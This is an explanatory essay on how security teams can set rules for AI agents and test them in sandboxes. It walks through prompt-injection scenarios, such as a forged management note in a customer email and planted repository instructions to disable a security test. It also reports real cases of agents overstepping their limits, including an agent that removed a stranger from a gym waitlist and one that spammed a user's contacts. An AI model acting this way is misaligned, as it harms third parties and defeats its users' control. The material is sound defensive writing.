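# Testing AI agents in a sandbox before wide use, and the rules security teams set first

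## What an AI agent can reach, and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. While a chatbot can draft a reply to a complaint and leave the rest to staff, an agent can also look up the order, send the reply and refund the customer. Organisations are giving agents access to email, source code, customer records and payments, which makes agents a concern for the security team, the staff who protect an organisation's systems and data, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO). One cautious approach is to write the rules for agents first, then try each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach. The organisation decides whether to expand, reduce or end the agent's use only after the trial. Whether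 this approach makes sense depends on what agents can reach and how they fail.

### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot change anything in a company's systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is guidance that Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It lists the components around the model as tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as an order database search or a function that sends email. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or jobs. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a task.

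The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and working environment. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and returns the result. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the task ends or something stops it. OpenAI's guide for security leaders, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), cautions that a harness does not itself isolate anything. Isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it. A harness on an employee's laptop may be able to open files, run commands and operate the browser there, even when the model runs on a provider's servers.

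An agent's tools log in to other systems with credentials (passwords, keys and tokens). These determine much of what the agent can reach. A good deal of agent security deals with the gap between that access and what the organisation wants the agent to do with it.

For example, an online shop might set up a refund agent to handle 1,000 customer requests a day. When a customer emails, the harness passes the text to the model along with the shop's instructions. The model requests the order, and the harness fetches it from the order database using a credential issued by the shop. If the model determines that a refund is due, it requests one, and the payment system rejects any amount above $50. The model then writes a reply, and the harness sends it. The shop can tolerate an occasional mistaken refund, but it considers sending one customer's data to another a serious error.

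### How an agent differs from an employee and from ordinary software

OpenAI compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor's record, notices unusual details, and decides whether to proceed or ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules quickly and identically every time, and stops when an invoice does not fit them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools, and continue when some information is missing. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means the agent may continue where the employee would have asked and the software would have stopped.

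Suppose the invoice agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. The employee would recognise a renewal as a new commitment and refer it to a manager. The conventional software would stop, because no rule covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription supports its task, and try to pay. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the payment passes every technical check, and the company enters a contract that nobody decided to enter. OpenAI addresses this by tying the agent's authority to the task and adding an approval step that the agent cannot complete itself. Routine invoices still go through, but a person must approve the renewal.

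The comparison may slightly favor employees, who also renew things they should not. But a person processes invoices slowly enough that colleagues have some chance of noticing a bad habit, and an agent can repeat the same mistake much faster.

Telling an agent in its instructions never to sign contracts helps, but the model can misread an instruction, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that LLM-based agents may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An enforced control is a limit imposed by software outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. The refund agent's $50 cap is an enforced control because the payment system applies it. If the cap were written only in the agent's instructions, the agent could exceed it. Vendors and security writers often call both kinds of limit "guardrails", so a claim that an agent "has guardrails"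 is not very informative unless it specifies which kind.

### Least privilege and blast radius

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The rule is much older than AI, and organisations break it mostly for convenience. The Australian guidance gives two everyday examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

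The blast radius is the harm an agent could still do with all its enforced controls working. OpenAI uses it alongside two related measures: the "reachable surface", which covers the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact, and the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential effect the agent can have before an independent decision is required. An agent can score well on one measure and badly on another. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval step limits what goes out through that channel, but sensitive records the agent has already read might still leak by another permitted route.

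For the refund agent, the financial loss is the easier part to estimate. If the payment system allows only one refund per request, 1,000 requests in a day could cost the company at most $50,000 at $50 each. If the system checks the size of each refund but not the number, the $50 cap limits losses much less, since twenty $50 refunds on a single order come to $1,000. In either case, the company can estimate its losses and may recover some of the money.

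The cap does not limit the serious error, which is sending one customer's details to another. The agent sends its replies itself, and nobody can take back an email that the wrong customer has read, so the main concern is how often this happens. At 1,000 requests a day, one such error in every 10,000 requests means one every ten days, or about 36 a year. The size of each leak depends on the order search. If the agent's credential gives access to the whole database, any customer's details can end up in any reply. If the search tool returns only the orders of the customer who wrote in, the agent can't reach most of that data, and it can leak mainly what its memory has kept from earlier customers.

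### Misreading, steering and excess access

An AI agent can cause harm because it misreads its task, an attacker steers it, or its access is too broad. These causes often occur together.

A public case of misreading came from an Australian gym in August 2026. A man the press called Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent he used as a personal assistant, to book his morning classes. According to Information Age's *ai agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and booked classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent moved him up one position and removed another customer from the queue. The day after ABC News broke the story, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice saying that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

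The agency classed the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user intended. Its earlier guidance gives a workplace example in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. Both goals leave out a condition that any person would have taken for granted (that other customers keep their places, and that the system stays secure).

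The gym story rests largely on Andrew's own account to ABC News, so the technical details deserve some caution. If it is right, it suggests that an agent can reach more than its owner has given it. Nobody gave Andrew's agent authority over other people's bookings, but the gym's system didn't block the change. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task will sometimes find a weakness that a human customer would never have looked for, and it can then reach whatever the systems around it fail to block.

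The refund agent could misread its task even without an attacker. Suppose a customer writes that she has received a stranger's parcel along with her own. To clear up the mix-up, the agent looks up the second order and sends her the stranger's name and address. This is good service as the agent reads its task, but it is the error the shop most wants to avoid.

Steering differs because somebody intends the harm. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. It works because, as OpenAI puts it, retrieved documents and tool responses can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as its user's instructions do. The Australian guidance describes an attacker who puts malicious prompts into a phishing email, so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware. No employee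 has to click on anything. The refund agent is exposed in the same way, since its job is to read emails from strangers. An attacker could add a fake note from the shop's management to an ordinary complaint, telling the agent to include another customer's recent orders in its reply.

Attackers can also steal an agent's credentials, compromise a tool it relies on, or simply ask the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. In one of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an agent installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program with broad privileges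 to act on their behalf.

The patching agent also shows why excess access should be treated separately. Broad access does no damage while an agent behaves well, but it determines how much damage the agent can do when it misbehaves. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports a real and fairly mild case. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw email him a news digest each morning. After he also gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, it bombarded him and his wife with more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Whatever caused the malfunction, it could not have reached his contacts without access to the messaging account.

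The stakes are higher inside a company. In another of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios, an agent similar to the refund agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using its stored permissions, although each request should have required a fresh check. Because little separates it from other agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The attack was deliberate, but most of the damage resulted from the organisation's own shortcuts.

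These causes need different remedies. Clearer tasks and approval steps reduce misreading, though no one can write down every condition that a sensible person would assume. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" against prompt injection. Organisations have the most direct control over access, and narrowing it also limits the damage from the other two causes. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent assigned to fix a bug finds instructions in the code repository to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may well try to follow them. If the repository's rules block the change, and the agent can propose code but not merge it, the attempt fails and the company loses only some time.

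### How widely organisations use agents

The newest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in AI agents. Genpact, which sells help with running them, released *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026) in November, based on a survey of 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. The 79% is weaker evidence of wide use than it looks. Only 20% reported using agents broadly and consistently across functions, and, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), Genpact's research lead acknowledged that respondents could count chatbots and copilots as agents in production.

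Two surveys from August 2026 gave lower numbers. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Caylent, which sells services for Amazon's cloud platform, surveyed 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada and found that 59.5% had agents in production. But as Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight* notes, every respondent was already exploring agents, so the figure doesn't represent companies in general.

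Government statisticians mostly ask about AI of any kind, and find lower use than companies that sell agents do. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, and that only 10% of those used it extensively. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put AI use among U.S. businesses at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives an official figure for agents, but it is surely out of date because the interviews took place in early 2025. At that time, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agents, or roughly one business in ninety.

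The surveys suggest that agents are common in large companies, though usually only in some functions, and much less common elsewhere. All the surveys depend on what managers know. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology at each business, and acknowledges that this method cannot detect shadow adoption, which is the use of AI by staff without the organisation's approval or oversight. The British statistics office found that 55% of workers reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it.

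## Why security teams would write rules before agents spread

The argument for writing rules before agents spread has four premises. Staff will start using agents whether or not the security team approves. Access that an organisation grants early tends to stay, because other systems come to rely on it. An agent that goes wrong does harm faster than people respond. A security team can write useful rules before it knows what staff will use agents for. If all four are true, a team that waits for more experience will have to write its rules around access it can no longer easily withdraw. Writing rules early still takes staff time, and the people who write them have little experience to go on.

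### Agents nobody approved

In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton tells fellow security chiefs that an employee somewhere in their organisation has already connected an agent to something without telling them. Clinton is deputy CISO at Anthropic, which sells agents built on its Claude models. He argues that refusing requests for agents leads to shadow adoption, where the security team has no record of what the agents do and usually can't turn them off.

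Surveys of unapproved AI use produce high figures, many of them from security vendors. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes that finding to the vendor Reco. Another vendor, BlackFog, found that 47% of security leaders had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools (Coker, *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, 2026). A further study reported that two-thirds of workers use unapproved AI tools (Hale, *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools*, 2026).

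All three are weak evidence about agents, because an "AI tool" can be a chatbot or a translation service. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an unapproved chatbot may leak data, but the chatbot can't take actions such as issuing a refund. Veeam, which sells data backup, surveyed organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa about automated AI workflows, which are closer to agents. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 70% of them admitted such workflows were handling sensitive data without full oversight. That 70% probably includes organisations whose workflows were approved but poorly logged, as well as those with unapproved workflows.

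In September 2025, Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025) of Google Cloud's security office acknowledged in *Blocking shadow agents won't work* that the threat of shadow agents "has yet to materialize", though Google sells agents itself. Since then, people have connected OpenClaw to their own gym bookings and text messages, and an employee could do the same with a work inbox wherever the employer's systems let outside software log in. The best independent figure is still the gap that the UK's Office for National Statistics found between workers who use AI and businesses that report using it, but it covers AI of every kind. So unapproved AI is common, but nobody has a good count of unapproved agents. Security teams would have reason to write rules even if there were only a few, since a single agent with access to a shared mailbox can leak what is in it.

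The pressure to put speed ahead of security may not come mainly from junior staff. *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a survey in which top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over security controls for AI. Clinton thinks people go around security mostly because the approved route is slow, so a rulebook that adds six weeks to every request would encourage them to do it. On this view, early rules are useful partly because they let employees find out quickly what is allowed. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see those agents.

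### Access that outlasts its reason

Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance illustrates the second premise with a hypothetical case. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.

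An attacker who compromises a minor tool in an agent's workflow could inherit all of the agent's access, then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs would look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity, so the security team would take longer to discover the attack.

The organisation can correct one of its two mistakes much more easily than the other. Rechecking an old permission takes an afternoon, but removing it is harder once other agents depend on it. Suppose the online shop launched its refund agent with a credential for the whole order database, because a search limited to the customer who wrote in would have taken another week to build. Three months later, a delivery agent gets addresses from the refund agent, and a stock-planning agent gets reasons for returns. Narrowing the credential now would break both agents, and someone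 would first have to discover that they exist. The change would involve three teams, when at launch one team could have done it in a week.

The agencies don't estimate how often this happens. Deloitte, which advises companies on AI, makes the broader claim that adding oversight later is likely to be slower and costlier than designing it at the start, and cites one of its own earlier articles in support. Software engineering has a similar old rule that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. Older charts show the cost of fixing a faulty requirement rising 37- to 250-fold by the time of testing.

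Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every citation for the rule led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related work. They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes and the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The median fix for a flaw in the requirements took 13 minutes during a requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The only significant rise was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

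This result undermines any case for early rules that relies on a fixed multiplier. It is weaker evidence about agents, because every project followed the same disciplined development process, most were small, and the data ended before delivery, when no customer or outside system yet depended on the software. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about the basic architecture of a large system may still be too expensive to change later. An agent's access is similar to architecture because other systems build on it, whereas the shop can rewrite a bad line in the refund agent's prompt in any month with about the same effort. A security team with little time would do better to decide early what agents may connect to and leave most other rules until it has seen some agents in use.

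### Harm before anyone responds

Clinton argues that agents work too fast for a response measured in days. He cites a statistic from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that studies the cost of security failures, that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) gives the same figure, down from 81 days in the previous study, and reports that organisations contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The study analysed 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, all of which had suffered at least one. It was sponsored by DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk.

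But the 67 days describe incidents involving people. Careless employees caused 53% of them, malicious insiders 27% and credential thieves 20%. Clinton applies the figure to agents, arguing that an agent that drifts from its user's intent is indistinguishable from an insider attack because both use legitimate access. The comparison is reasonable for detection, but a misbehaving agent should be easier to stop once detected, because the company can revoke its credentials in minutes and has no employment dispute to manage. The time before anyone notices is therefore the part of the delay most likely to carry over to agents.

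The refund agent handles about 42 requests an hour, so the possible loss depends heavily on how soon staff stop it. If it starts refunding everyone and staff stop it after an hour, the $50 cap limits the loss to about $2,100, provided the payment system allows only one refund per request. Over 67 days, the agent would handle 67,000 requests and could pay out $3.35 million, although the shop's accountants would surely notice long before then.

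Misdirected customer data is easier to miss, because a customer who receives a stranger's address may just delete the email. At one error in every 10,000 requests, 67 days would produce six or seven leaks. If a faulty update raised the rate to one in 100, the same period would produce 670. Better monitoring shortens the time before someone notices, but the Five Eyes agencies caution that agents can outpace human monitoring. Until someone notices, the damage depends on limits the shop set beforehand. This is the best reason to set some limits early, and it holds even if the 67 days turn out to be a poor guide to agents.

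### Writing rules before the uses are known

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty with setting rules early. While a technology is new and easy to change, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time these effects were obvious, too much else depended on the car for change to be easy.

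Two of the premises conflict, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. Security teams have a reason to act early because access becomes harder to withdraw over time, but early on they know the least about what agents will do.

Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which includes several ways out. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, that it does little damage in the meantime, and that they can undo the damage at little expense. He also recommended keeping options open and managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on a technology.

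Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much is worth spending, since the mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. He argues that if prediction is really impossible, there is no more reason to choose a flexible design than any other. But he thinks most technologies fall somewhere between knowing nothing about the consequences and learning about them too late. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

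Agents look more like the electric car, because they are new but act through logins, databases and payment systems that security teams have protected for decades. The shop already knows that leaking the order database would be serious, even though it can't predict what customers will write next year or how the next model will interpret it.

Security teams need less foresight to write a rule about an agent's access or effects than one about its capability. For example, a rule that a refund agent may read only the orders of the customer who wrote in stays useful whatever the model can do. But if a team sets no limit on contacting other systems because the agent never tries to, it is relying on a guess about the model that the next upgrade may prove wrong.

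Clinton describes such an upgrade at Anthropic. An agent that helped staff respond to security incidents could read production logs, post in Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived, then messaged an agent that could write code to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. Clinton concludes that organisations should limit what agents can access and do, rather than rely on what they believe today's model can't do.

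The story, a company's account of its own product, supports his conclusion but also complicates it. When the team assessed the agent before launch, the worst outcome it could come up with was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. After the upgrade, the worst outcome was a code change that contained a log line. The agent's permissions were the same, but Slack connected it to another agent that had more. A rule based on each agent's permissions separately would not cover this. The human review requirement worked because it applied to an effect, new code reaching production, regardless of which agent had started the chain.

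Early rules will sometimes be wrong, and some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. If the refund agent's search is too narrow, customers who write from a second email address get no help until a member of staff steps in, but the shop can loosen the limit within a day. If the search is too broad, the shop may not find out until there is a leak it can't undo. By Collingridge's standard, it is better to risk being too strict, at least while that doesn't drive staff to unapproved tools. This partly answers Croy's objection about cost, because the shop can tell which mistake is much easier to reverse without knowing how often leaks will occur.

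### Block, restrict, allow or absorb

Security advisers disagree about how much to permit while the rules are still immature. Some of the disagreement, but far from all of it, reflects what they sell.

In December 2025 the technology research firm Gartner told its clients to block AI browsers, which have a built-in agent that can read pages, fill in forms and carry out transactions. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes Gartner's three analysts as saying that chief information security officers must block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the risks they listed include prompt injection, stolen credentials, wrong purchases, and employees telling the browser to complete their security training.

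The case for blocking is strongest where an organisation cannot narrow an agent's access. Techzine's *Gartner warns that AI browsers put security under pressure* explains that AI browsers act inside sessions where the user has already logged in. The browser can do more or less whatever the employee can do on every site the employee has open. Least privilege is hard to apply there, so blocking the browser may be the only dependable limit. A ban on one type of program is also easier to enforce than a ban on agents in general.

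However, Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. Chuvakin and Kaganovich claim that blocking earlier generative AI often increased unapproved use, though they only "presume" that the same will happen with agents. Gartner's advice to block "for now" also has no clear end. Its analysts expected mistaken actions by agents to remain a concern and thought that cautious organisations might need to block for longer. They assessed the browsers of 2025, so a company that still follows the advice should check whether their reasons apply to current products.

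The Five Eyes agencies, none of which sells agents, would allow them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also ask organisations to consider simpler solutions first, including whether a repetitive process needs to exist at all. They reason that because evaluation methods and standards are immature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. If nobody can reliably measure how often an agent will fail, it makes sense to use it where failures would do little harm.

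Read literally, the advice rules out the refund agent because it handles customers' personal data. The shop could still use an agent with no access to orders or payments to sort incoming complaints by topic, which would be safer but much less useful. Even the complaints may contain personal details. The agencies don't seem to expect everyone to stop there, since their guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and advises on widening access in phases. It is probably better to treat "low-risk only" as a starting point that an organisation needs good reasons to go beyond.

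Clinton, Chuvakin and Kaganovich, who all work for companies that sell agents, would allow them within limits. They argue that without an approved agent, people will often use an unapproved one. Clinton's team asks what untrusted content an agent takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and whether the security team can see what it does. The refund agent takes in a lot of untrusted content, since every email comes from a stranger, so the shop would have to limit its actions tightly. Clinton says he aims to find the conditions under which he would approve a use, and that a team waiting for zero risk would never approve anything.

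The case is persuasive where staff can easily connect an agent of their own. Google's three scenarios, all invented, are less convincing. In one, a sales director installs a public email agent, which mistakes a client's confidential restructuring plans for a message from a new customer and includes details from them in a welcome email. Chuvakin and Kaganovich suggest that an approved agent with safeguards could have helped. It might have, but an approved agent can also misread an email. Approval gives the organisation logs, limits and an off switch, but whether these would have stopped the email depends on whether the agent could send it without review.

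Other advisers see little need for special rules. In *CISO Edge*, a Gartner research note from August 2025, Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne argue that most AI security risks do not need new controls and that separate AI governance, though useful for setting foundations, gets in the way of effective security. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend handling agents within existing security frameworks, reasoning that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Under this approach, the refund agent would go through the same access review, logging and incident planning as any other software that can make payments. The shop would avoid a second committee, and the people who already understand its payment system would judge the agent.

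However, existing practice may not be enough. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. In an ordinary access review, reviewers would approve Anthropic's incident agent and its code-writing agent one at a time, and might never consider what the two could do together.

An organisation can combine these positions, as Gartner and the Five Eyes agencies both do. The shop might ban AI browsers, put the refund agent through its normal payment review and limit it to a narrow search and a $50 refund cap. The advisers disagree mainly about how far enforced controls can make up for a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. A cap largely does so for refunds, but the agencies' caution is harder to answer for customer data, because controls added after a leak cannot undo it.

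### What security teams are doing

Security teams do seem to be slowing agents down, though the main evidence again comes from a vendor. Apono, which sells access management, surveyed 250 senior security professionals in December 2025, all at organisations with at least 250 employees. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 98% said security and data concerns had affected their agent projects. A single extra review step was enough to count, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. Some 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. Only 21% said their organisation felt prepared for attacks involving agents.

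This is consistent with the evidence of shadow adoption. A security team can delay only the projects it hears about, and a long delay may persuade an employee not to mention the next one.

Deloitte surveyed a much larger group, 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries. Of these, 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear boundaries on which decisions an agent may make alone, real-time monitoring and a record of the full chain of an agent's actions. The respondents were all directly involved in the AI programmes they were assessing, so the true share with mature governance may well be lower. Deloitte also reports that the companies succeeding with agents began with lower-risk uses and built up governance before scaling. That fits the case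 for early rules, but well-run companies might write rules first and succeed with agents for other reasons.

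## What design guidelines for agents should say

To stop its refund agent from sending one customer's details to another, the online shop can put a rule in the agent's instructions, publish the rule in a staff policy, or build an order search that returns information only about the customer who wrote in. Only the search still protects customers if the model misreads an email or an attacker manipulates the model.

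### Instructions, policies and enforced controls

A large language model reads its instructions and all other text as one sequence and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by passing commands and data to the database separately. David C thinks language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they have no separate channel for commands.

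Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by labeling outside content as data. Clinton reports that newer models resist injection better, although some attacks still succeed. But an attacker can keep trying. If one malicious email in 1,000 worked, and each attempt were independent, someone who sent 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

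A written policy is addressed to people. It can require the shop's developers to build a narrow search, and a manager can discipline someone who ignores it, but it has no effect on a model that has already gone wrong. The shop still needs a policy, because somebody has to decide that a leak is worse than a late refund before developers can build software that reflects that decision. A good guideline pairs each rule with the system that enforces it or, when no system can, names the person who checks.

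Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also prefers enforced controls. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block the tool rather than merely tell the agent to avoid it. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a second model may be the better filter. OpenAI accepts model-based checks as advisory, but warns against relying on them alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

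Enforced controls can also fail, for example if a developer sets up the search wrongly or leaves another route to the same data open. However, a security team can inspect and correct a faulty search, whereas nobody can list every email that might mislead a model.

### Rules for identity, access and approval

Each agent should have its own identity, an account it shares with no person or other agent. If the refund agent logged in as a customer service employee, the records would not show which of them had opened an order, and blocking the agent would lock the employee out too. IMDA recommends a central register that links every agent identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and records whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user.

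A named owner matters most when an agent works unattended with an employee's authority. Clinton sees little ambiguity about who is accountable when an agent has a single-purpose account, or when an employee uses an agent at the keyboard and answers for the result. Accountability becomes unclear when the agent uses that employee's access in systems the employee is not watching.

An agent's access should also end when its task does. A stolen password for the order database works until someone changes it, but a thief can do little with a credential that opens one customer's orders for ten minutes. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, goes further with its payroll agent, which IMDA describes in a published case study. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Separate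 hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes, so it has no personal data to leak.

IMDA adds that an agent should not have more access than the person who authorises it, or be able to pass its access on. These limits would have stopped the insider in the Australian guidance who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs. Expiry dates alone are not enough in an emergency. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave its credentials valid, while cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Guidelines should therefore require that staff can both end tasks and cancel credentials.

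Permissions should cover specific actions, because a connection to an email account may let an agent read, draft, send and delete messages. Clinton recommends that an email agent that also reads web pages should only draft external messages and leave a person to send them. If a company's greatest fear is a deleted database, he would remove the delete action from the agent's tools. He concedes that an agent with a browser or a command line might still delete the database another way.

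Some actions need a person's approval because nobody can undo them. IMDA gives permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments as examples. In its case study, Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

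Dayos puts password resets in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. They seem only partly reversible, because the company can cancel a reset that the agent granted to an impostor but cannot take back what the impostor read in the meantime.

Approval also depends on the reviewer's attention. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take, since very few rejections or very fast decisions may mean that reviewers have stopped reading. A good agent would also produce few rejections, so the shop could check whether reviewers are reading by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue.

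A list of approved tools prevents an agent from using whatever it happens to find. The list needs upkeep because, as OpenAI notes, an update can let a read-only connection change records. Reviewers should also consider tools together, since reading private data and sending messages are each fairly harmless alone, but an agent that can do both could leak the data. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines agents built into outside vendors' software to that software by default.

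Finally, an agent should not be able to alter the logs of its own actions, or investigators can't rely on them after an incident. OpenAI recommends that organisations record at least who started the task, which agent acted, which tool and destination it used, who approved the action and what changed. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works. Keeping full copies of emails helps investigators but creates another store of private data to protect. Vendors do not always supply complete records. Clinton acknowledged in July 2026 that Anthropic's formal audit logs did not yet cover Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, although customers could send its activity to their own monitoring systems.

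### Four questions and the Rule of Two

A security team needs a way to decide how strictly to apply these rules to a particular agent. Clinton's team at Anthropic uses its four questions, which cover untrusted content, actions, blast radius and observability. The team treats content as untrusted if an attacker could plausibly write or alter it, as with outside email, web pages and public code. It estimates blast radius by roughly multiplying scope (from one file to the whole organisation) by severity (from an annoyance to a serious incident). For observability, the team must be able to tell the agent's actions from a user's in its usual monitoring system.

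An agent that takes in no untrusted content is much less exposed to injection from outside. Clinton goes further and says that it has almost no agent-specific risk, but his own example suggests that this is too strong. His team judged that Anthropic's incident-response agent read nothing untrusted, yet after a model upgrade, it surprised them by enlisting another agent.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, turns part of this assessment into a test with a yes-or-no answer. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

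- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the organisation needs some other reliable check.

The most damaging injection attacks need hostile input, valuable access and a way to act. In Meta's example, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant to collect the private contents of an inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, if it works in a test account with nothing private in it, or if a person checks each message before it goes out. The designer can choose whichever of these inconveniences the user least.

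Anthropic's questions cover the same chain as Meta's rule. Untrusted content corresponds to A and actions to C, while the blast radius depends heavily on B. Observability has no counterpart in the rule, because a log helps the company notice a leak sooner but doesn't stop data from leaving. The questions are better for judging how bad an incident could be, while the rule is harder for a hurried project team to argue with.

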